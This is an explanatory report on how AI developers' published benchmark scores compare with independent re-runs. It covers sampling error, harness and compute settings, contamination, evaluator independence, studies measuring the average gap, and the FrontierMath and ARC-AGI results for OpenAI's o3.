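# AI Developers' Capability Claims and What Independent Tests Later Found

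## What is a capability claim, and what counts as an independent check?

A capability claim is a public statement by an AI developer (the company or laboratory that makes or sells an AI system) that the system can do a particular task. It usually includes a number, for example that the system answers 85% of the questions on a reasoning test or closes two in three customer complaints without human help. Buyers, investors and regulators rely on these claims, but few of them can test them. An independent check is any test of a capability claim run by a party the developer does not control.

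Most of the claims concern large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with supporting software, carry out long tasks on a computer. Outside testing of these systems is new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing "are only beginning to emerge". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

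### What a developer publishes at launch

The launch announcement is a blog post or press release meant to persuade. It comes with a benchmark table, which compares the new system's test scores with those of rivals, and often a system card, a longer document in which the developer describes its own tests of the system's abilities and risks. The developer may also give a demonstration, a video or live session of the system doing a task. Viewers see only the run that the developer picked and don't learn how many others failed.

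Some capability claims are much easier to check than others, even within one announcement. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it said the model had "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks", which nobody can test as it stands. It also reported that the model scored 86.8% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anyone with access to both models can check those scores. Chan looked at several such announcements in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) and concluded that headline claims often mislead, while specific claims about benchmark results are "almost always correct". That is one researcher's judgement, and it is fairly old for this field.

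Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to a company's financial statements, which the company prepares and an outsider then verifies. Outside verification of system cards is inconsistent. Many cards omit the details of outside tests, and some mention outside testers without naming them.

### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score is normally the percentage of tasks the system gets right. GPQA Diamond, which developers often include in the results tables they publish when launching a model, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

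The number looks like a fact about the model alone. It also depends on a string of decisions by whoever ran the test:

- Model version. One product name can cover several models. The GPT-4 figure in Anthropic's table came from OpenAI's launch post of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found Turbo ahead of Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that allowed a comparison.
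- Test-time compute, the amount of computation a model may spend on a question while answering it. Users often control it through a "reasoning effort" setting. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, found one hosting route on which the correct setting never arrived, so that an OpenAI model performed the same at all three levels of effort.
- Harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, gives it tools and decides what it remembers (many testers call it a scaffold). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, a change of harness alone moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.
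- Subset of questions. OpenAI ran only 477 of those 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that scored 70% on the 477 and would have failed the other 23 has a full score of 67%.
- Number of attempts. Under a rule that testers call pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any one of k tries succeeds. A model with an even chance on every problem scores 50% with one try and 94% with four.
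- Grading. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice letter. Free-text answers often go to a second language model that acts as judge, and a lenient judge produces a higher score than a strict one.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o reported an MMLU score of 88.7%, using a prompting method that makes the model reason step by step. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the method used for the other models in the same comparison.

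Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through harness, prompts, tools and test-time compute. A tester who does too little of it will underrate the model. A tester can also overdo it, for example by trying fifty prompts on the test questions and reporting the best result, which partly fits the prompt to the test. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an alliance of government institutes, therefore tells evaluators to tune on one portion of the questions and report results on another. It counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

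Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks. A model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. One remedy, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is to keep part of every question set secret. If a model does much better on the published part than on a comparable secret part, the published part was probably in its training data.

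### Sampling error

Even with every setting fixed, a score is an estimate. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are a sample of the questions that someone might have written, and a different 198 would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply ordinary statistics to the problem. The basic quantity is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the figure the model would reach on an endless supply of similar questions. For a proportion p of correct answers to n questions,

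standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

A model that scores 70% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 198), or about 3.3 percentage points. An interval of two standard errors either side contains the true figure about 95% of the time, so the plausible range is about 64% to 76%. If two models both score around 70% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4.6 points, so one model could lead by eight or nine points through luck. Comparing them question by question on the same test usually reduces this uncertainty. To halve the standard error, a tester needs four times as many questions.

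Small leads in launch tables often fall inside this range. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public ranking were not statistically significant. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings, got averages from 74% to 80%, and could not distinguish the spread from chance. The standard error covers only random variation. A poor harness or a contaminated model shifts the score in one direction, and adding more questions does not correct it.

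### Re-runs, fresh tests and field trials

A hypothetical developer announces that its coding model "solves 60% of problems", and explains in a footnote that the model solved 300 of the 500 problems in a public benchmark, with one attempt at each, in the developer's own harness. A reader might conclude that the model got 60% on that test, that it can solve about 60% of similar problems, or that it would take over more than half of a programmer's work, and each of these conclusions needs a different kind of check.

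In a re-run, an outsider gives the same system the same test. If the developer reported 60% and the outsider gets 57%, the gap (the developer's figure minus the independent figure) is 3 points. Two runs on 500 problems can differ by that much through chance, so the claim stands. If the outsider gets 45%, chance cannot plausibly explain the 15-point gap. Either the developer's number was wrong or the two parties ran the test differently, and the outsider cannot tell which unless the developer has published its harness and settings. A re-run also cannot detect memorised answers, because a model that has memorised the benchmark will score 60% for the outsider too.

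The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's scores and investigate large discrepancies, because a faulty hosting service can degrade a model without obvious signs. This advice is sensible, but it means that testers look hardest for bugs when their scores differ from the developer's. As a result, scores from published re-runs probably match developers' scores a little more often than scores from blind re-runs would.

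A fresh test measures the same ability on new questions the system cannot have seen. Suppose the outsider commissions 200 new problems and the model solves 82 of them, or 41%. That is 19 points below the claimed 60%, and the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so luck cannot explain the gap. The developer can reply, often fairly, that the new problems are harder. The outsider can check this by giving both sets to human programmers, or to an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If they do equally well on both, difficulty does not explain the gap either. The outsider has then refuted the claim that the model solves 60% of such problems in general, though the developer may have reported its own result accurately.

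A test stays fresh only if someone keeps its questions secret, and governments have started doing this. NIST's new evaluation programme withholds its test data from models before testing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026). The programme begins with models that handle images as well as text.

A field trial tests a model in real use, such as in a classroom or a software project, ideally with a randomly chosen comparison group. A software firm might toss a coin for each of 400 jobs to decide whether the programmer may use the model, and then compare the hours. If a precise enough trial finds that the jobs take just as long with the model, the firm has refuted the reading of the claim that matters most to buyers, that the model saves its programmers work. The 60% may still hold on the benchmark and on new problems. Perhaps the programmers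 spend the hours they save on finding and fixing the other 40%, but the firm can't tell that from the hours alone. The result also applies only to those programmers and jobs, and by the time it comes out the developer may have replaced the model.

### Degrees of independence

A tester outside the developer's control may still depend on the developer for money, test questions or access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They define independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and model access.

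The familiar worry about testers' independence is money, since testing organisations rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up rubber-stamping, as happened in financial auditing before 2008. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Smaller favours also matter, such as the credits that OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, donated for Epoch AI's experiments on its platform. Epoch AI disclosed the donation and said it kept full editorial control.

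A tester can also refuse all such help and still have an interest in the result. *IBIB* (2026) ranks eleven business AI systems and was produced without credits or discounts from any vendor. Its authors' employer, Iterate.ai, paid the full $245.99 in model fees, but it also competes with several of the vendors in the ranking.

Who owns the test questions matters because a developer that has a copy can train on them or tune its harness to them, perhaps unintentionally. Keeping them private reduces that risk, but it also prevents readers from inspecting them for errors or slant, a limitation *IBIB* discloses about its own private question set. The questions also become less private with use, because an outsider testing a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there, and developers often decline to guarantee that they will not train on them, as Brundage and colleagues note.

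Anyone can pay to send questions to a model on public sale and read its answers, which testers call black-box access. An outsider needs the developer's consent to see the model's internal workings, try a version with fewer safeguards, or test before release, and early access has rarely started more than a few weeks before launch. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access they needed never reached more than partial independence.

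It is fair to let a developer correct factual errors in an evaluator's report before publication, but a power to delay or cut the findings makes the check less independent. Because most contracts between developers and evaluators are confidential, readers usually cannot tell whether a developer has that power. A developer's control over an evaluator's notes and records can also undermine a review, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

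In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, and disputes over publication soon followed (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups and set out protocols on conflicts of interest, publication and disclosure periods. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot looked much more restrictive than the access OpenAI had promised. Under the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, one of the four groups, obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least allow for them.

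Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent testing currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Illinois has passed a law that will require large developers at the frontier of AI to undergo yearly outside audits on catastrophic risk, starting in 2028.

### Who does the checking

A handful of organisations produce most of the well-known independent figures:

- Epoch AI runs benchmarks on new models and publishes the results on a public hub.
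- ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests and keeps some of the puzzles secret.
- METR, also a non-profit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, partly under access agreements with developers.
- Artificial Analysis is a company that runs a common set of benchmarks on the major models and ranks them.
- Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. Both have tested models before release.
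- Academic groups range from Princeton's HAL project, which compares AI agents, to education researchers who run trials in schools.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that non-profits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time staff dedicated to safety testing as of January 2026.

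## How large is the usual gap between a developer's score and an outsider's?

Measuring the usual gap requires many pairs of scores in which a developer and an outsider tested the same model on the same benchmark. Three studies since 2024 have collected many such pairs. The developers' scores were higher on average in all three, with average gaps ranging from less than 1 point to 5 points. All three studies compare developers' scores with re-runs of the same benchmarks, which can't detect whether a model memorised the answers.

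### Two question-and-answer tests

The oldest of the three is a Stanford University study, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024), which tested 25 models on MMLU using HELM, Stanford's open-source testing software. As far as possible, every model got the same prompt, with the same five worked examples for each subject, and had to reply with the letter of its answer. The biggest gap was 5.0 points, for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Across all 25 models, the developers' scores averaged 0.7 points above Stanford's.

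That average combines two groups with different gaps. For the eight closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's servers, the mean gap was +3.1 points, and Stanford's score was lower than the developer's for all eight. For the 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the mean gap was −0.5 points, and Stanford's score was slightly higher than the developer's for 13 of them. Chance is unlikely to explain a 3-point gap, because MMLU has so many questions that a model scoring 80% has a standard error of about a third of a point.

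Differences in setup explain at least some of the gap. Anthropic's servers rejected HELM's standard prompt for the Claude 2 models, and the Claude 3 models answered in full sentences until the testers added an instruction to give only a letter. OpenAI and Google had tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders never received. Developers also chose prompting methods that suited them. Google reported a headline MMLU score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using a method in which the model reasons through each question many times and gives the majority answer if there is a clear one. With ordinary prompting, it scored 83.7%.

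Outsiders disagreed with one another too. Google reported 71.8% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Mai and Liang got 70.0% and another research team got 65.2%, so the gap is 1.8 or 6.6 points depending on the re-run. Comparisons between models can also change. Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by 0.4 points in Anthropic's launch table and by 2.2 points in Stanford's runs, although Stanford used a slightly later version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI had reported on.

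Epoch AI made a similar comparison with newer models on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the strongest model it had tested itself and looked up the score in the developer's release documents. The last column below shows the smallest gap that Epoch AI's statistical test would have flagged.

| Model | Developer's figure (%) | Epoch AI's figure (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap needed for a flag |
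|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 (from a third party) | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

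The test divides each gap by the standard error of Epoch AI's score and flags the model if the ratio is above 1.96 or below -1.96, the usual cut-offs for 95% confidence. For Llama 4 Maverick, the ratio is 2.8/2.8, or 1. No model came near either cut-off, and Epoch AI took this to suggest that "systematic over-estimation is rare".

The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. If every developer had inflated its score by 3 points, the test, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, would have detected a typical case at most about one time in five.

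A consistent exaggeration of that size would be easier to see in the average. Mistral's row has to come out first, because Mistral published no GPQA Diamond score and Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven gaps average +1.1 points, and six of the seven are positive. If the errors in the seven scores are independent, the standard error of that average is

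√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0 points,

so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to +3.1. Zero is inside that range, but so is a habitual exaggeration of 3 points.

Even this is rough, because the standard errors mostly reflect which questions happened to be on the test. For Claude Opus 4.1, the sampling error of a 198-question test is 3.1 points, almost the same as Epoch AI's standard error of 3.2. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. The remaining error comes from variation between runs, which testers reduce by averaging 8 to 32 runs of GPQA Diamond. A question-by-question comparison could therefore detect much smaller gaps, but Epoch AI would need the developer's answers to each question, which launch tables don't include.

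The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations, because a developer that had added 10 points to its score would very probably have stood out. It is also some evidence that the split Stanford found between closed and open-weight models was temporary, because the mean gap is about 1.3 points for the four closed models among Epoch AI's seven and 1.0 for the three open-weight ones.

The scores could still agree less than they appear to. Epoch AI treats its own score as the true one, so a flaw in its method would go unnoticed. Testers also tend to check their setup against the developer's number, which makes agreement more likely.

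### Fifteen benchmarks at once

*Close, But How Close?* (2026) is much broader, covering 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. It is the work of one fellow in SPAR, a research programme on AI safety and governance. Developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. That whole interval is above the range for Epoch AI's seven models.

The study ran no tests of its own. It took 2,315 developers' scores from LLM Stats, a site that collects them from papers and announcements, and 5,031 independent scores from Artificial Analysis. A further 353 came from Epoch AI's database, about half of them developers' own figures. The hard part was deciding which entries belonged together, since each source has its own names for models and benchmarks. The study gave this job to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, in three steps:

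1. The model sorts the names of organisations, so that "Google", "DeepMind" and "Alphabet" count as one.
2. Within each organisation, it groups the names that seem to refer to the same AI system and gives each match a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. If the confidence is below 0.85, the study asks three more times, with more randomness in the model's answers each time. It accepts the match if all three answers agree, and otherwise rejects it or leaves it for a person to review.

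Benchmark names go through the same process, which is meant to distinguish, for example, the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME mathematics competition. Asking Gemini three times helps with borderline cases but won't catch mistakes it makes consistently.

Each pair then gets a quality tier. A Gold pair matches on the model, the benchmark and the test method. In a Silver pair, one of these matches is uncertain, and in a Bronze pair, the test methods are openly different. When the sources don't record how a test was run, the language model has to judge whether the methods matched. This is probably the weakest point in the design, because public databases usually list developers' scores without the test settings.

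SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's methodology page, is frank about such problems. It refers to an audit that found 27 of them and names three as severe:

- Variant selection that leans toward reasoning models. Many products come in versions that spend more or less computation on an answer. Pairing a developer's score for the strongest version with an outsider's test of a weaker one creates a gap out of nothing, and the opposite mistake hides one.
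- Rules of thumb for converting scores to a common scale.
- Arbitrary thresholds for outliers. The study sets a pair aside if its gap is more than three standard deviations from the mean for its benchmark. In a group of n values, none can be further from the mean than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations, which is less than 3 when n is 10 or below. The study has about 13 pairs per benchmark on average, so on some benchmarks the rule probably can't exclude anything, however wrong an entry is.

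The methodology page also contradicts the headline result. Its example is MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, for which the developer reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. The page calls this 0.2-point gap "typical of the overall mean over-reporting bias", which is wrong about the mean because 0.2 is far outside the study's own interval. It may be closer to the gap for an ordinary pair of scores. The study describes the gaps as skewed to the right, meaning that a minority of very large ones raises the average, and the example comes from the same test on which Epoch AI found such small gaps. A median would show the size of an ordinary gap, but the headline figures don't include one.

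If the study treated the 194 pairs as independent, an interval of 1.5 points either side of the mean implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With gaps this varied, the mean of 5 points may not be typical. For example, if 160 of the pairs had a gap of 1 point and the other 34 had gaps of about 24 points, the mean would be 5, but almost none of the pairs would have a gap close to it.

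The project was designed mainly to compare American and Chinese AI, and it found no significant difference in over-reporting between the two countries' developers. The home page gives a p-value of 0.29, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13 and slightly different counts of models and benchmarks, so the two pages probably come from different runs of the analysis. Both values are well above the usual 0.05 threshold. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that Chinese developers' scores are uniquely unreliable, but the gaps vary so much that the analysis could easily miss a difference of a few points.

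### How many scores have a partner?

Most published scores can't be used to measure this gap because only one party has reported them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from a single party.

In most of the 98% of cases that lack one of the two scores, the missing score is the developer's, so 98% is not the share of developers' claims that went unchecked. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the database had scores for 401 models. Outsiders alone had reported on 383, developers alone on 6, and both on 12. So 12 of the 18 models with a developer's score also had an outside one. By November 2026 the project's live site, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, had grown to 134,652 results, counted separately for each model, benchmark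 and measure. Third parties had reported 92% of them.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, but for only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. The database misses some outside work. For example, it lists OpenAI as the only source of a GPT-5 score on FrontierMath, although Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself.

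Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where different organisations had scored the same model on the same part of a benchmark with the same measure. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, but that is a share of all the combinations of model and benchmark with results from more than one party (about 65 of roughly 900). In most of those combinations, the parties seem to have reported different measures or different parts of the benchmark, so their scores couldn't be compared, and the 7.2% figure counts them as agreeing.

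Both percentages include disagreements between two outsiders, so neither measures the gap between developers and outsiders. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact, another outside evaluator, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 models come in several sizes, so the two may have tested different ones. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the highest is from Artificial Analysis, an outsider.

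Mismatched names probably account for some of these divergences. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 by hand, they found that their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks, and they acknowledge that merging two different benchmarks would create false disagreements. The 5% threshold also does not account for sampling error, which on a test of 200 questions can be more than half that size. In November the live site showed 21% of groups diverging, down from 52% five months earlier. The share depends heavily on which results are in the database and is too unstable to quote as a general rate.

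The database also records whether a score comes with the settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests this means just two settings: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and the maximum length of its output. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries had only 16.6% of these settings filled in, and the developers' had 0.0%. A blank field doesn't prove that the developer kept the setting secret, because a setting published in a paper may have been lost when someone copied the score into a table. But without the settings, someone using the database can't tell whether they explain a gap between two scores.

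Developers' technical reports rarely include an outsider's score. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) took a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models and found third-party evaluations in eight of them, including four of the 26 reports from 2024 onward. Even the count of eight is generous, because it includes the Mistral 7B report, which mentions an independent human evaluation rather than a re-run of its benchmarks. The sample covers only models whose documentation links to a paper, so it leaves out the least documented ones. Language models read the reports and a script confirmed that their quotations were real, but no person has checked the results. The two main models agreed on whether a report included a third-party evaluation in 93% of cases.

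The same audit found that in 22 of the 40 reports, the developer had copied some or all of the rival models' scores in the results table from elsewhere. Only eight developers had re-run the models they compared against under one setup. When scores are copied, a lead of 2 or 3 points may come entirely from a difference in setup, as the MMLU re-runs illustrate. Re-running everything is better, although a developer has little reason to get the best out of a competitor's model.

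### Why the averages disagree

The kind of test probably explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's 1-point gap and SPAR's 5-point gap. GPQA Diamond uses multiple-choice science questions, which leave a tester few decisions. Epoch AI uses each company's default temperature and no system prompt, while OpenAI's published test code sets its own temperature and gives some older models a system prompt describing them as helpful assistants. These choices make little difference to modern models' scores on the test.

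On agentic benchmarks, the way a tester connects to a model can make a very large difference to its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, depending on which of two programming interfaces the tester uses to reach its model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that some hosting services also cut answers short or returned errors, and that they were worse at running newly released models, which are the ones outsiders most want to test. A failed request that counts as a wrong answer lowers the outsider's score and widens the gap. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes the repository behind Evaluation Cards, reports that different testing software gives different scores for tests with the same name.

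Matching errors add to the difference, and they probably don't cancel out. A developer normally announces the score of its best configuration, with the most computation and sometimes with tools. If a study pairs that score with the wrong outside result, that result is more likely to come from a weaker configuration than a stronger one, so mistakes push the average gap upward. Epoch AI and the Stanford team chose their pairs by hand from a few dozen models at most, which left much less room for this error than a pipeline processing thousands of entries.

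The available pairs of developer and outside scores aren't a fair sample of all claims. A pair exists only if the developer published a score and an outsider could run the same test, which mostly means public benchmarks and released models. Claims about unreleased systems or private tests have no outside score to compare, so no average includes them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that the outside scores from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are not the most cited.

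A developer can also create a gap without reporting anything false, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs a test five times, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and publishes the best result. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so an outsider who runs the test once will on average get a score 2.3 points lower. That alone is more than the mean gap in Epoch AI's table.

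On a well-known question-and-answer test, the developer's score will probably be perhaps 1 to 3 points higher than a competent outsider's. SPAR's 5-point gap may be a fair average over a wider mix of benchmarks, but it depends on a matching process of unknown accuracy, and subtracting 5 points from every announced score would be a mistake. Nobody has a trustworthy average for agentic tests yet.

Positive and negative gaps also offset each other in an average. In the Stanford data the mean gap is 0.7 points, but the mean size of the gap, ignoring its direction, is 1.6. The developers' scores for Mistral 7B and GPT-4 were 3.5 and 4.0 points above the re-run. The gaps in the best-known disputes, such as those over OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath and over the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, are far larger than these averages. Each dispute had particular causes, which can be found only by looking closely at the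 model version, the computing budget and the harness.

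## Why did headline reasoning scores fall when outsiders tested them?

The largest well-known gaps come from tests of reasoning, mostly in mathematics and abstract puzzles. In most of these cases, the developer's score was probably accurate for the system it tested. The score fell because outsiders tested a different version of the model with less computation, or compared the model with its rivals on equal terms.

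### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding, began as 300 original problems in three tiers. Tier 1 problems are roughly at the level of hard undergraduate questions, and Tier 3 problems are close to the exploratory problems that early-career researchers work on. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a program can mark it.

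OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored slightly over 25% on FrontierMath, while the best earlier models had scored less than 2%. Mark Chen of OpenAI said on the launch livestream that o3 reached this score with aggressive test-time compute settings. OpenAI's chart also had a darker bar for o3 at about 7%, which the company didn't explain. Some readers guessed that it showed the score from a single ordinary attempt at each problem.

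OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI tested it within days. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that it scored about 10%, behind two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini (15% to 19%) and o3-mini. That was 15 points below the score from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, and chance can't explain the gap.

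Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page that also documents the main benchmark, suggests that OpenAI's score may have been higher because the company used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute or a different set of questions. OpenAI attributed the difference to changes in the model. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said OpenAI had made the released o3 faster and cheaper to run than the version it demonstrated in December, Candid.Technology reported.

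The change of questions explains at most 6 points of the 15-point gap, assuming that Epoch AI's 290 problems include all 180 in OpenAI's older set. The released o3 scored 10% on the 290 problems, so it solved about 29. If all 29 were among the older 180, it would have scored 16% on that set, which is 6 points higher.

Test-time compute could plausibly explain the rest. Epoch AI capped the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, for each problem. It raised this cap tenfold to a million in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, so o3 must have had about 100,000 in April. It is unclear how many problems o3 failed because of the cap. Repeated attempts can also raise a score. When Epoch AI later pooled 20 runs of o4-mini, the model had solved 33% of the problems at least once, about twice its score in a single run. A system making 20 attempts would score 33%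 only if it always recognised a correct answer, and real systems choose less well than that. Even so, extra computation could produce a gap like o3's without a change of model.

Nobody outside OpenAI tested the preview model on FrontierMath, so the effect of the change in model can't be separated from the effect of the computing budget. The 25% was probably a true result for the preview on a very large budget. But most people who heard that "o3" had scored 25% would have expected the released o3 to do the same, and it scored 10%. If the dark bar in OpenAI's chart did show single attempts, it was the best guide to the released model's performance, but OpenAI didn't explain what it showed.

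The gap was larger for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in early 2025, than for o3. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high reasoning effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it could run Python code. Epoch AI also let the model run Python, and got 11%. The question set again explains only part of the 21-point gap. Even if all of the 32 or so problems that o3-mini solved for Epoch AI were in the older set, it would have scored 18% there, which leaves 14 points unexplained.

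This time the announcement used the name of a setting that users could select. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that OpenAI's results came from drastically longer reasoning than users could get. In the same comment, posted on the 2025 essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, he added that the model was often good at using the extra time to catch its own mistakes.

The scores by difficulty fit his account, since longer reasoning would probably help most on the harder problems. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini solved 28% of the problems in the hardest tier, almost as high as its overall score. In Epoch AI's tests, o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers. This evidence is indirect because Epoch AI said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

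### OpenAI's ownership of the questions

When OpenAI announced o3's score, the public did not know that the company owned the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission under the contract to name it as the funder. It requested permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

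In December 2024, Epoch AI was still preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would never receive, so it could not yet test o3 without OpenAI having the answers. According to The Decoder, Glazer said he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate but that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model". OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and said it had not used them to guide o3's development.

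The later results are mostly reassuring. A model that had memorised the answers to most of a test would not score 10% on it, so OpenAI almost certainly did not train the released o3 on the solutions. The holdout gives a more direct check. In 2026 Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, on FrontierMath and compared the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with those it had held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results, including those for Tier 4, a set of harder problems added in 2025:

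| Part of FrontierMath | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Score on these | Held-out problems | Score on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model scored 10 percentage points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others, but the standard error of that difference is 7.5 points. On Tier 4, it scored 30 points lower on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 7 of 28 compared with 11 of the other 20, but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

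A holdout of this size would probably reveal an advantage of 20 points on Tiers 1–3 but could easily miss one of 5 points. OpenAI can also read the statements of all 290 problems in those tiers, and a developer could learn something from the questions alone, such as which branches of mathematics to emphasise in training.

### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

The other headline score in the o3 announcement came from an outside tester, ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 puzzles kept off the public web. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much computation.

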